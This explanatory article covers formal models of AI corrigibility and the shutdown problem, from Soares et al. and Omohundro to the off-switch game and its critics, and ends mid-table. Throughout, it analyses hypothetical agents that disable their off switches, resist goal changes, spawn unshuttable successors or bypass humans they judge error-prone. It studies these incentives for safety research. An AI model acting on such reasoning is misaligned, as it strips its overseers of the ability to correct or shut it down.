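# How the choice of formal model produced opposite verdicts on AI corrigibility

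## What corrigibility is and what a formal model can say about it

In AI safety research, corrigibility is an agent's tendency to tolerate or assist correction by its makers, including being switched off. An agent here is any system that picks its actions to bring about some result. The question of corrigibility mainly arises for agents that can work out that people may switch them off and can do something about it, unlike a simple chess program. Since 2010, computer scientists and philosophers have built mathematical models of this situation, with differing results. In one model, a machine that is unsure what people want leaves its off switch alone, while in others, useful machines tend to interfere with the switch.

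### Four behaviours

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, introduced the notion in a short workshop paper. They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists many kinds of outside correction, and they set four behaviours as the minimum:

1. The agent at least tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
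3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least tells the programmers about the fault.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems. Any agent it creates must be corrigible too.

People who talk about an off switch usually have the first of these in mind. The other three deal with a machine that stops whenever its operators tell it to but undermines the switch in other ways. It might talk them out of ever using the switch, leave a broken switch unrepaired, or pass its work to a second program that has no switch. In *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) sum up the whole idea by asking whether an agent will cooperate when its makers try to fix a mistake in its design.

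*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), which still starts from the 2015 definition, proves that corrigibility and net benefit to people are logically independent. A machine that halts on command may do only harm until it is halted, and one that does a great deal of good may ignore every command. Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) uses the word more narrowly, calling a goal corrigible if it allows the changes that people request through designated channels.

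Soares and colleagues think it is a mistake to seek the four behaviours by penalising their opposites, such as deceiving the programmers or blocking the button. An agent with a reason to mislead its programmers still has that reason after they add a penalty for deception, so it now has a reason to look for ways of misleading them that the penalty's definition of deception doesn't cover. Soares and colleagues compare this approach to fixing a toaster that burns bread by installing a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. They want a system that never has such incentives in the first place, and most of the formal work since then has also been about incentives.

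### Why almost any goal gives a reason to avoid shutdown

Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which appeared in a conference volume in February 2008, gives the standard explanation of why a machine would have such an incentive even if nobody gave it a survival instinct. His example, in the transcript he published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is a robot that plays chess. The robot plays no more chess once it is off, so any action that lets someone switch it off scores very badly by its only standard, and it will act to prevent that. It doesn't have to fear death or value its own existence, because survival is a means to more chess.

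Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes the same argument about a robot whose only job is to fetch coffee. He wrote on a workshop slide, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" (Russell, 2017). In his 2016 Scientific American article, *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, the robot disables its own off switch to make sure it can fetch the coffee, and it has a reason to kill anyone who might interfere.

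The same reasoning applies to other kinds of correction. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent that learns its programmers meant to give it a different goal still has no reason to accept the change, because it judges the change by its current goal, and by that goal the change is bad.

Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, holds that this argument covers almost any simple goal, except some "perverse" ones such as the goal of turning yourself off. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that an agent may have several goals, and that staying on doesn't necessarily help with all of them taken together just because it helps with one. For example, a coffee robot might also care about doing what its owner wants. Disabling its off switch would then help it make coffee but go against its owner's wishes, and what it does depends on how much weight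 each goal carries. Thorstad adds that anyone worried about catastrophe needs an even stronger premise, because a catastrophe would itself undermine many of the goals an agent might have.

The informal argument seems nearly conclusive for an agent that has one goal and nothing to weigh against it. For a more complex agent, the conclusion depends on what the agent values, what it believes and what it can do. People have also argued informally for the opposite conclusion. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) cites the view that an AI has no reason to resist shutdown unless someone programs self-preservation into it. The paper addresses this disagreement by writing down an exact decision problem for the robot, solving it, and then varying the assumptions to see how the robot's behaviour changes.

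### The vocabulary of the models

The models draw on decision theory, and the coffee robot is enough to explain most of the terms.

A **utility function** gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent favours. For example, the robot might score 1 if the coffee arrives and 0 if it doesn't. Saying that a robot "favours" or "wants" something is shorthand. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) lets readers who dislike such talk substitute "acts like it wants", and the mathematics is the same either way.

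**Expected utility** is the average of those numbers, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 20% chance that someone will press its off switch on the way to the kitchen. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected utility is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. If it disables the switch first, its expected utility is 1, so a robot that maximises expected utility disables the switch. Now suppose that disabling the switch takes a minute and the coffee arrives lukewarm, worth only 0.9. The robot still disables the switch, since 0.9 is more than 0.8. If the chance of a press were only 5%, the robot would leave the switch alone, since doing so would have an expected utility of 0.95.

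A **prior** is the set of probabilities an agent assigns to possible human goals before it observes anything. A new household robot might start out 70% sure that its owner wants coffee and 30% sure that she is trying to give it up. If she then groans at the sight of the cup, the robot should become more confident that she is trying to give it up. How much its confidence changes depends on its prior, and a robot that started out 100% sure of either goal would never change its mind.

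A **lottery** is a set of outcomes, each with a probability. For example, one lottery might give an 80% chance of coffee and a 20% chance of shutdown, while another gives tea for certain. An agent that would choose the first over the second prefers the first lottery. In Thornley's framework, each outcome is a history, meaning a full sequence of actions and states of the world, and the probabilities are the agent's own beliefs.

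An agent can have preferences between lotteries without having a utility function. Under a classical theorem that goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s, an agent whose preferences are orderly enough behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Omohundro gives the usual argument for having orderly preferences. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles and spend money without ending up better off. The theorem also requires *completeness*, which means that, of any two options, the agent weakly prefers at least one to the other, or ranks it at least as high. Omohundro's argument doesn't support completeness, because a traveller who has no view on how two cities compare isn't travelling in circles.

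An agent can lack a preference between two options because of **indifference** or a **preferential gap**. Someone choosing between two ten-pound notes is indifferent, so if you add a penny to one, she will take that one. She may also have no preference between a week in the mountains and a week by the sea, but if she still has none when the mountain trip gets a pound cheaper, as may well happen, she has a preferential gap. In Thornley's definitions, an indifferent agent weakly prefers each option to the other, while an agent with a gap weakly prefers neither. Completeness rules gaps out. The distinction matters for shutdown because a robot that is merely indifferent between finishing its errand and shutting down stops being indifferent as soon as the errand gets slightly more attractive.

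### Two statements of the problem

Soares and colleagues chose to formalise the shutdown problem rather than all four behaviours at once, because shutting a machine down is a crude way of correcting it and raises the same difficulties in a simpler form. In their set-up, the programmers have drafted a utility function to represent their own goals, but they don't trust the draft, so there is a shutdown button. The problem is what utility function to give the agent instead, subject to five desiderata. Thornley, a philosopher then at Oxford, later stated the problem in three parts.

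| Five desiderata for a utility function (2015) | Three-part problem for an agent (2024) |
|---|---|
| It gives the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button | The agent shuts down when someone presses the button |
| It gives no incentive to prevent the press | The agent does not try to prevent or cause the press |
| It gives no incentive to press the button or otherwise cause the press | (same clause as above) |
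| It gives an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands | (no counterpart) |
| Otherwise, the agent maximises the programmers' draft utility function | Otherwise, the agent pursues goals competently |

The last row rules out a robot that does nothing, which would satisfy every other demand but which no company would want. The reason for the ban on *causing* the button press is less obvious. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that would gain from shutdown but can't reach its own button, so it might do deliberate harm to frighten humans into pressing it. Thorstad drops the ban from his own version because he sees nothing clearly wrong with an agent that encourages its operators to shut it down when its actions would lead to catastrophe. Both points are fair, because the clause as written forbids a robot from warning its operators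 about itself as well as from setting fire to the kitchen to frighten them.

The main difference is the missing fourth row. An agent that shut down on command but left a helper program running would technically satisfy the shorter list. The omission is only partial, because Thornley counts building copies that ignore the button among the ways an agent might get round it. He also acknowledges that corrigibility requires the agent to repair the button, to let people modify its architecture, and to keep doing both as it changes itself and creates subagents. Neither list covers repair, or altering an agent rather than stopping it, so a solution to the shutdown problem would leave a good part of corrigibility unsolved.

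The five desiderata are also narrower in scope than the three-part problem. They constrain a utility function, so they apply only to an agent that has one. The three-part problem applies to any agent, including one whose preferences have gaps and so can't be described by a single utility function.

### What a formal verdict looks like

Every result in this literature has the form "under these assumptions, this agent has this incentive". In the lukewarm coffee example, let *p* be the robot's estimate of the chance of a press and *c* the utility it loses by disabling the switch. Leaving the switch alone is worth 1 − *p* and disabling it is worth 1 − *c*, so the robot has an incentive to disable the switch whenever *c* is less than *p*. The algebra is correct, but one can dispute the assumptions that the robot values only delivered coffee, that disabling the switch always works, and that a press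 gives the robot no information relevant to its goal. Without the last two, the result may be different. If the robot aims to give its owner what she wants, and it takes a press as a sign that she doesn't want the coffee, it loses nothing by stopping.

An incentive of this sort is a comparison between the values of two options, so predicting what an agent will do requires a further assumption. Thornley assumes that an agent reliably won't take an action if it strictly prefers another available one. Under his theorems, agents that meet certain conditions will manipulate the button, so he concludes that anyone who wants to be sure an agent won't do so must be sure it breaks at least one of those conditions. No one claims that the models closely resemble real machines. Soares and colleagues say that they don't expect to use their techniques to fit shutdown buttons to actual agents, and that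 they study the button because it is a small model of a larger problem.

The main verdicts come from three bodies of work. One is the off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set out in 2016. In this game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a human decide. If the robot is unsure what the human wants and the human is rational, the robot does best to let the human decide.

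Utility indifference is an older idea. Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010) proposed correcting an agent's utility function to make the agent indifferent to a chosen event, such as its own destruction. Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015) gave an example of an "indifferent" agent with no motive to manipulate how people select its values. In 2015, Soares and colleagues tried a version of the idea on the shutdown button and found at best an unstable balance, in which the agent may still have reasons to tamper with the button and won't give up any utility to keep its successors shutdownable.

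Thornley's three shutdown theorems, published in 2024, concern agents that meet ordinary-looking conditions, such as having complete preferences. They show that such agents, if discriminating and patient enough to be useful, will often try to prevent their shutdown button from being pressed, or try to get it pressed, even when they must give something up to do so.

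## The off-switch game: deference from uncertainty about human goals

The off-switch game gives the most hopeful of the three verdicts. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote the paper with his advisers Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell. He later told AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk, that they wanted to bring some of the ideas in Soares and colleagues' *Corrigibility* into a model that includes a human. He also said that when Russell talked to other AI researchers about the dangers of their work, the point that people can turn a system off kept coming up. In *The Off Switch*, his slides on the same research, Hadfield-Menell gives this view to "Sarah", a fictional sceptic who thinks it means we needn't worry about advanced AI.

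### The three moves

The game has two players, a human and a robot. The robot is considering a single action, whose utility *U* for the human may be positive or negative. The human knows *U* when choosing, but the robot has only a prior over it. The robot aims to maximize the human's utility, so the players share a goal and differ only in what they know. Researchers call such models assistance games.

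The robot moves first and has three options:

1. It can act at once, bypassing the human. Disabling the off switch is one way of doing this.
2. It can defer, which means telling the human what it would like to do and waiting. She then either lets it go ahead or switches it off.
3. It can switch itself off.

It may seem odd that the robot gets to choose whether anyone can switch it off. Hadfield-Menell's answer on AXRP is that he and his co-authors wanted to measure a machine's incentive to escape oversight, and they couldn't measure it without giving the machine a way to escape. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set the value of shutdown at 0, which gives these payoffs:

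| Robot's move | Human presses the switch | Human doesn't press it |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | *U* | *U* |
| Defer | 0 | *U* |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Both players receive the same payoff, so each cell needs only one number. The human's choice matters only in the middle row.

Suppose a household robot finds a box of old papers in the hall and considers throwing it out. It is 75% sure that the papers are rubbish, in which case throwing them out is worth 4 to its owner. There is a 25% chance that she needs them, in which case throwing them out is worth −8. If the robot acts at once, the expected utility is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × (−8) = 1. If it switches itself off, the utility is 0. If it defers to an owner who always makes the right choice, the papers are thrown out only if they are rubbish, so deferring has the highest expected utility, 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 0 = 3.

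### The incentive to defer

The incentive to defer, Δ, is the expected value of deferring minus the value of the robot's best alternative. In the example it is 3 − 1 = 2. To write it in general, let π(*U*) be the probability that the human lets the action go ahead when its utility is *U*. This function is her policy. With E standing for the average over the robot's beliefs,

Δ = E[π(*U*) · *U*] − max{E[*U*], 0}.

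The maximum is there because the robot has two alternatives to deferring, and deferring has to beat both. A little algebra separates them:

Δ = min{ E[−*U* · (1 − π(*U*))], E[*U* · π(*U*)] }.

The expression before the comma is the gain from deferring rather than acting at once. These two moves differ only when the human presses the switch, in which case deferring saves her from an action worth *U*. The expression after the comma is the gain from deferring rather than shutting down, which comes from the cases where she lets the action go ahead. For the box of papers, these gains are 0.25 × 8 = 2 and 0.75 × 4 = 3, and Δ is the smaller one, 2.

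Hadfield-Menell distinguishes the incentive for corrigible behaviour from the incentive for functional behaviour. A robot without the first bypasses its owner, while one without the second switches itself off and is no use to her. A positive Δ means the robot has both incentives.

### Theorem 1: a rational human

The human is rational if she lets the action go ahead whenever *U* is at least 0 and presses the switch whenever *U* is negative. By Theorem 1, if the human is rational, then Δ is at least zero, so deferring is never worse than the alternatives. If the robot also gives some probability to *U* being positive and some to its being negative, then Δ is greater than zero, so deferring is better than every alternative.

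The proof is short. A rational human presses the switch only when the action would harm her, so the robot's gain from deferring rather than acting at once is the harm it expects to avoid, which is the probability of harm times its average size. She lets the action through only when it does her no harm, so the robot's gain from deferring rather than shutting down is the benefit it expects to keep. Neither gain can be negative. If harm and benefit are both possible, both gains are positive, and so is the smaller of the two.

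The robot reasons roughly as follows: if the human lets me go ahead, the action must be good for her, and if she switches me off, it must be bad for her and I avoid a mistake. This still holds if the robot is nearly certain the action is good, although it then gains very little by asking. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) works through an example of Russell's in which Rob, an AI assistant, may book an expensive hotel for Alice. If Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely, then booking outright has an expected utility of 10 and asking first has an expected utility of 18. If the range is −10 to 90, Rob is 90% sure she would like the hotel, and the expected utilities are 40 for booking outright and 40.5 for asking first.

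Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their reasoning exactly analogous to a known result about the value of information, a version of which the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967. Someone who has to choose now picks the option with the highest average value, while someone who can learn something first can pick the best option for each case that might turn up. The average of those best values is never lower than the highest average value of any single option, so free information can't leave a decision-maker worse off in expectation. For the robot, choosing now is worth max{1, 0} = 1. If it could find out what the papers were before choosing, it would get 4 in three cases out of four and 0 in the other, for an average of 3.

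According to Neth, Good's proof requires that learning does not itself reduce the agent's utility, that the agent maximises expected utility, and that it is certain to update its beliefs by the rules of probability. Deferring also differs from learning, because Good's decision-maker gets the information and then chooses, while the deferring robot lets the human choose. This makes no difference if the human is rational, because she does what the robot would do if it knew *U*.

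### Why uncertainty usually makes no difference

The result is a little surprising, because in much of AI research a machine's uncertainty about its own objective doesn't affect its behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that in the standard model of planning, an agent that is unsure of its reward function can replace the possibilities with their average without changing how it acts. If the robot had to choose between throwing out the box and switching off, it would throw out the box whether it believed the value was certain to be 1 or had a 75% chance of being 4 and a 25% chance of being −8, since the average is 1 either way.

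That shortcut works only if the agent can't learn anything more about its reward, but it can learn from an owner who can switch it off. Asking her gains 2 for a robot that believes its reward is either 4 or −8, but nothing for a robot that is certain its reward is 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues base their whole argument on this difference. They say a machine will probably have a reason to either protect itself or switch itself off if it doesn't treat being switched off as evidence against its own estimate.

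### A robot that is certain

Corollary 1 covers a robot that is certain of *U*. For such a robot, deferring is optimal only if the human is rational. There is now just one value of *U*, so the formula for Δ needs no averaging. If *U* is 0 or more, the gain over acting at once is the smaller one, and

Δ = −*U* · (1 − π(*U*)).

If *U* is negative, the gain over shutting down is the smaller one, and

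Δ = *U* · π(*U*).

Neither expression can be positive, and each is zero only if the human makes the right choice (or if *U* is 0, so the choice doesn't matter). The paper's formula appears to have the two cases swapped. As printed, Δ could never be negative, which would contradict the corollary the formula is meant to prove.

A robot that is sure the papers are rubbish gets 4 by acting at once. If its owner never makes a mistake, asking also gets 4, and the robot is indifferent. If the owner makes a mistake one time in a hundred, asking is worth 3.96, and the robot prefers not to ask.

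Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out in a footnote that a robot may still need an off switch even if it knows its owner's utility function exactly, because it may lack some fact about the world. For example, the robot may know how much she values her passport but not that she put it in the box last night. If the robot is nonetheless certain that throwing out the box is worth 4, it will interpret her refusal as a mistake.

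### A switch that goes off at random

If a faulty switch replaces the owner and cuts the power at random a quarter of the time, whatever is in the box, the robot disconnects the switch. Leaving it connected would give the robot the action's average value of 1 only three-quarters of the time, which is worth 0.75 × 1 = 0.75, while acting at once is worth 1.

The rational owner also stops the robot a quarter of the time, but deferring to her is worth 3. That is 2.25 more than deferring to the random switch, and the whole difference comes from her stopping the robot only when its action is harmful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the random switch to lightning.

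Deferring to a random switch is never strictly best, because its value is a weighted average of the values of acting and shutting down, which can't be higher than the larger of the two. Deferring can tie for best if the switch is certain to do what the robot would have done anyway, or if acting and shutting down are worth the same.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that the shutdown problem of Soares and colleagues is essentially this random version of the game, and that their own tie is analogous to the earlier result that the robot is at best indifferent. On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell attributed the difference to what the agent can learn. As he reads the older model, it has no human from whose behaviour the agent could learn about utility, so the agent already has all the information it will ever get. The value of shutdown matters much more with a random switch, where the robot is willing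 to leave the button alone only if shutdown is worth exactly 1, the same as acting. With the rational owner, it strictly prefers to leave the button alone for any shutdown value between −8 and 4.

In his slides, Hadfield-Menell concludes that for almost any fixed reward function, a robot facing a random switch will be either useless or dangerous. He considers three solutions and finds none of them satisfactory. Designers could penalise the robot for switching itself off, but then they have to draw up a blacklist of bad actions. They could make the robot believe that shutdown always comes at the right moment, but if that is true, he sees no reason to build an off switch, and if it is false, the robot has a wrong model of the world. Or they could make the robot indifferent to shutdown, but then it has no incentive to keep the switch working. He proposes instead that the robot not be given a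 fixed objective.

### A human who makes mistakes

Rational owners are hard to find, so suppose that she makes the wrong choice at a rate *e*, whether or not the papers are rubbish. When they are rubbish, she lets the robot throw them out with probability 1 − *e*. When she needs them, she lets it do so by mistake with probability *e*. Deferring is now worth

0.75 × 4 × (1 − *e*) + 0.25 × (−8) × *e* = 3 − 5*e*.

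Acting at once is still worth 1, so the robot defers only when 3 − 5*e* is greater than 1, or when *e* is below 0.4. At exactly 0.4 it is indifferent, and above that it throws out the box without asking. At an error rate of one half, her answer is no better than a coin toss, and deferring is worth 0.5.

Another way to find this threshold is to work out what the robot would believe if she said no. With an error rate of 10%, a refusal lowers the probability that the papers are rubbish from 75% to 25%, and the expected value of throwing them out drops to −5, so the robot would keep them. With an error rate of 40%, a refusal lowers the probability only to two thirds, and the expected value is exactly 0. With an error rate of 45%, the robot would still rather throw them out after a refusal, so it doesn't give her the chance to refuse. The robot defers as long as a refusal would change its decision.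 Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, calls this "calculated deference" and says it makes him a bit nervous, since the robot's calculation could be wrong.

The owner can give the robot a reason to bypass her by refusing good actions, but not by approving bad ones. If she approves everything, she is useless as a check, but asking her is still worth 1, the same as acting at once, so the robot gains nothing by bypassing her. If she never approves a bad action but refuses more than two thirds of the good ones, the robot does better without her.

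For a robot that leans towards acting, there is a general formula for the threshold. It is the expected harm divided by the sum of the expected harm and the expected benefit. In the example this is 2 ÷ (2 + 3) = 0.4. It can't be more than one half, and it gets close to zero when the robot sees hardly any chance of harm. Neth's two hotel bookings fit the same formula:

| What the robot believes about *U* | Act at once | Defer to a rational human | Error rate at which deferring loses its advantage |
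|---|---|---|---|
| 4 with probability 75%, −8 with probability 25% | 1 | 3 | 40% |
| Anything from −40 to 60, all equally likely | 10 | 18 | about 31% |
| Anything from −10 to 90, all equally likely | 40 | 40.5 | about 1.2% |

In the last row, Rob is fairly confident but far from certain, and he stops asking Alice once she errs more than about one time in eighty. Theorem 1 still holds, because Rob has a positive incentive to ask when Alice is perfectly rational. But that incentive is so small that even a small amount of human error reverses it.

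### Theorem 2: uncertainty against human error

People don't make all mistakes equally often. Most of us are more likely to get a choice wrong when it hardly matters. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore consider a *noisily rational* human, whose probability of letting the action go ahead is

π(*U*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*U*/β)).

β measures how noisy her choices are. As β approaches zero, she becomes perfectly rational, and as it grows, her choices approach coin tosses. For any β, she is least reliable when *U* is near zero, where her choice makes little difference.

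With β = 4, the robot's owner lets it throw out rubbish about 73% of the time and papers she needs about 12% of the time. Deferring to her is worth about 1.95, so the robot asks. It stops asking once β rises above about 13.7, where she lets it throw out rubbish only 57% of the time and papers she needs 36% of the time.

For Theorem 2, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the robot's belief about *U* is a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ². Then

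Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C).

**|μ| Pr(C)** is what the robot would expect to lose by deferring to the human if her decisions were unrelated to *U*. C is a correction, in which she overrides the robot's best guess. If μ is positive, the best guess is to act, and a correction means she presses the off switch. If μ is negative, the best guess is to shut down, and a correction means she tells the robot to go ahead. If her decisions were unrelated to *U*, the average loss per correction would be |μ|.

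The term σ² E[π′] is the robot's gain from the human's decisions depending on *U*. Here π′ is the slope of her policy, meaning how much more likely she is to allow the action when it gets slightly better. If the slope is positive on average, her choices carry information about *U*. The variance σ² measures how much the robot has left to learn.

The formula comes from splitting the value of deferring into two parts. The average of a product is the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures how far two quantities move together. For a normal distribution, the covariance of *U* and π(*U*) equals σ² E[π′] by a standard identity. The same split works for the box of papers, although the robot's belief there isn't normal. With a rational owner, the covariance is 2.25, which is the difference between the rational owner and the random switch. The mean is 1 and the probability of a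 correction is 0.25, so the expected loss is 0.25, and Δ = 2.25 − 0.25 = 2, as before.

The robot therefore has a positive incentive to defer exactly when E[π′] exceeds |μ| Pr(C)/σ². If this average slope is negative, meaning the human tends to block better actions more often, deferring is never the robot's best choice.

For the noisily rational human, the average slope is E[π(1 − π)]/β. The slope is small when β is large because her choices then depend little on *U*. It is also small when π(1 − π), the variance of her yes-or-no choice, is near zero because she gives almost the same answer every time. If she nearly always presses the switch, for example, pressing it gives the robot almost no information.

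Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. They think a responsible car wouldn't offer the toddler a prominent off switch. The car has little doubt about what it should do, so σ² is small. The toddler would struggle to tell whether anything was wrong with the driving, let alone respond sensibly, so β is large. Together these make Δ negative, which seems to be the right answer here. They add that the argument depends on the toddler's limited reasoning and wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability.

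The example is convincing because everybody agrees that the robot should bypass a toddler. But the robot makes the same calculation about every human, using its own estimates of σ² and β. If it mistook an adult for a toddler, it would bypass her too, and nothing in the formula prevents that.

### How uncertain should the robot be?

If the human is rational and the robot's belief about an action's value is normally distributed, the robot's incentive to defer always grows with the variance of that belief and weakens as the mean moves away from zero. Hadfield-Menell concludes that, to stay corrigible, a robot must be more uncertain when humans make more errors. This might suggest that designers should make robots as uncertain as possible.

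A robot with no idea what its owner wants will ask her permission, but it will be of little use to her because it won't know what to propose. Suppose it could do ten things this morning, and she would welcome only one. If it ignores every hint about which one, nine out of ten of its proposals will end with her switching it off.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measure this loss in a modified game in which a designer builds a robot for an unknown customer. The designer knows from market research how utilities vary across customers, and the robot also gets a noisy signal of what this particular customer wants. The designer could keep the robot uncertain by making it believe the signal is less reliable than it is. This increases the robot's incentive to defer, but the average value it produces for customers peaks when its uncertainty matches the evidence and falls beyond that point. The value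 falls faster when the robot has more actions to choose from, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect incentives for oversight to be harder to create as an AI's decisions become more complex.

They advise designers to represent the real uncertainty about each action as accurately as possible, because an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) rebuilds the model so that nature moves first and fixes the human's utility, and it describes this trade-off as a fine balance between uncertainty and usefulness.

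In the box-of-papers example, overconfidence can lead the robot to make the worse choice. Suppose the true odds that the papers are rubbish are still 75 to 25, but the robot is 97% sure that they are. It then calculates that it should ask its owner only if her error rate is below about 6%. If she makes mistakes 10% of the time, the robot throws out the box without asking. Under the true odds, throwing it out has an expected value of 1, while asking her has an expected value of 2.5.

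In the off-switch game, designers must therefore still get something right in advance. Instead of writing down the correct goal, they must give the robot a well-calibrated belief about possible goals. That may well be easier, since a belief can be spread over many goals without identifying the right one, but the theorems don't prove that it is.

### What the game leaves out

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the game deliberately simple, and they compare it to the Prisoner's Dilemma for that reason. They intend it to represent situations with many people, many machines, deception and physical force, up to all of humanity facing all AI systems. They leave out any cost of disabling the switch, any human doubt about the robot's plans, and any disagreement between humans.

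They also acknowledge three larger limits. The game has only one round, in which the robot makes one proposal and gets one answer. On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell observed that the robot's uncertainty about the objective decreases over repeated rounds. Since its incentive to defer comes from that uncertainty, a robot that defers at first might later stop. A human who knows that the robot is learning may also behave differently in early rounds to teach it for later ones.

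A second limit is that the robot has only one source of information, the human's decision about the switch. With another source, it might disable the switch, learn what the human wants, and then decide for itself. Suppose the robot could lock its owner out of the room and, without penalty, read the papers until it was certain whether she needed them. This would be worth 3, as much as deferring to a perfectly rational owner. Deferring to an owner who ever makes a mistake is worth less than 3, so the robot would lock the door. I think this limit matters, because a capable machine would learn most of what it knows about people from sources other than its off switch.

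The third limit is misspecification, an error in the robot's built-in prior that leaves the truth outside what it can learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the robot's prior over *U* matches the distribution *U* is drawn from, and they leave the effects of a wrong prior to future work. They also leave open whether the robot might manipulate the human, though they expect the link with the value of information to remove any incentive to mislead her about her own preferences. Later critics challenged these and other assumptions. Neth, for example, doubts that a robot can count on learning what people really prefer. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues drop the assumption that the human knows everything the robot knows.

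## When the human errs or the machine's assumptions are wrong

The off-switch game supports deference only if the human's choices are good enough to be worth waiting for and the robot's beliefs about what she wants are roughly right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues let the human make one kind of mistake and assumed that the robot's prior was correct. Later papers relaxed both conditions further. When only the human is unreliable, a robot that bypasses her still acts for her benefit, at least as the model measures it, but a robot whose own assumptions are wrong can do her great harm by bypassing her.

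### Any belief and any pattern of mistakes

Theorem 2 covers a human who errs mostly when little is at stake, and a robot whose belief follows a bell curve. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, by Tobias Wängberg and four colleagues, drops both restrictions. The human has only two options, so any mistake she makes amounts to picking the worse one. Wängberg and colleagues therefore treat a human who is right with probability *p* as a perfectly rational player who has her real utility function with probability *p* and its exact opposite the rest of the time. The robot can't see which of these it is facing. It needs five numbers to decide what to do:

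1. the probability that the action is good for her
2. its average utility if it is good
3. its average utility if it is bad
4. the probability that she chooses correctly when it is good
5. the probability that she chooses correctly when it is bad

The first three give the expected benefit *B* and the expected harm *H* of acting. For the box of old papers, *B* is 3 and *H* is 2. Let *r* be the rate at which she refuses good actions and *a* the rate at which she approves bad ones. Acting at once is worth *B* − *H*, and deferring is worth

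*B*(1 − *r*) − *Ha*.

The robot does better to act without asking whenever *Br* is greater than *H*(1 − *a*). The left side is the benefit she would lose by refusing good actions, and the right side is the harm she would avoid by refusing bad ones. An owner who refuses half of the good actions and approves 40% of the bad ones loses 1.5 and avoids 1.2, so the robot throws out the box without asking her. (The theorem as printed has the probability of a correct choice where the last term needs the probability of a mistake, but the proof has it right.)

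The five numbers are a complete account only if the owner's chance of a mistake doesn't depend on how much is at stake, although Wängberg and colleagues present them as complete for arbitrary beliefs and arbitrary human error. Suppose that throwing out rubbish is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability, so that the average is still 4. If she wrongly refuses whenever it is worth 1 and approves whenever it is worth 7, she is right about half of the good actions, and the formula gives half of the expected benefit, or 1.5. She actually keeps 0.75 × 0.5 × 7 = 2.625, so the formula undervalues the oversight of someone who errs mainly when little is at stake.

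### A robot that learns from her choices

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, find it artificial to model a fallible person as someone who minimises her own utility, and point out that the robot in that game never learns her preferences. In their version, the human first sends the robot a list of her past choices. The robot estimates her utility from the list and then acts, does nothing or defers. This is a signalling game, because a player with private information sends a message to one without it.

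Their example is risotto. The robot sees a few comparisons, such as that she prefers 6.5 units of butter to 3.5, and estimates how much she would like any other amount, with a margin of error around each estimate. She is boundedly rational, meaning that she reasons within limits. When two recipes are nearly as good as each other, she may pick the worse one. The robot then considers replacing her best recipe with a new one, and the results depend on whether its estimate has any margin of error left:

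| | Robot is certain of her utility | Robot is uncertain of her utility |
|---|---|---|
| Human is rational | No other move beats deferring | Deferring is always optimal |
| Human is boundedly rational | Deferring is never optimal | Deferring is optimal if the robot is uncertain enough relative to her errors |

Uncertainty is therefore necessary but not sufficient for deference to a boundedly rational human. The robot with the box of papers is only 75% sure that they are rubbish, but it still bypasses an owner who is wrong more than 40% of the time.

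A robot counts as certain here if its estimate has no margin of error, whether or not the estimate is correct. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that nobody should build the robot on a model that outputs only a best guess, which is how they view an ordinary neural network. In their 1,000 simulations, the human sent 30 noisy comparisons, and the robot that kept only a single best estimate never deferred, as the mathematics implies. In the same simulations, three ways of representing uncertainty, from crude to accurate, led to fairly similar decisions, so even a rough margin of error lets a robot decide much as it would with an accurate one.

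Benavoli and colleagues also consider what happens if communication lowers the human's payoff. A robot with no uncertainty then never defers, even to a perfectly rational human, because deferring would otherwise be only as good as acting alone. An uncertain robot defers only if it expects the gain to exceed the loss. For example, a robot that is 99% sure the papers are rubbish expects to gain only 0.08 by asking an owner who never makes mistakes, so it won't ask if the interruption lowers her payoff by 0.1.

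### A rational human who knows less than the robot

The human whom Garber and colleagues model doesn't know everything the robot knows, but she is still perfectly rational, and both players still receive the same payoff. In their File Deletion Game, a human wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The robot has some code that works on only one of the versions, and only the robot knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. Running it has these payoffs:

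| | Legacy code (for 1.0) | Modern code (for 2.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | 3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
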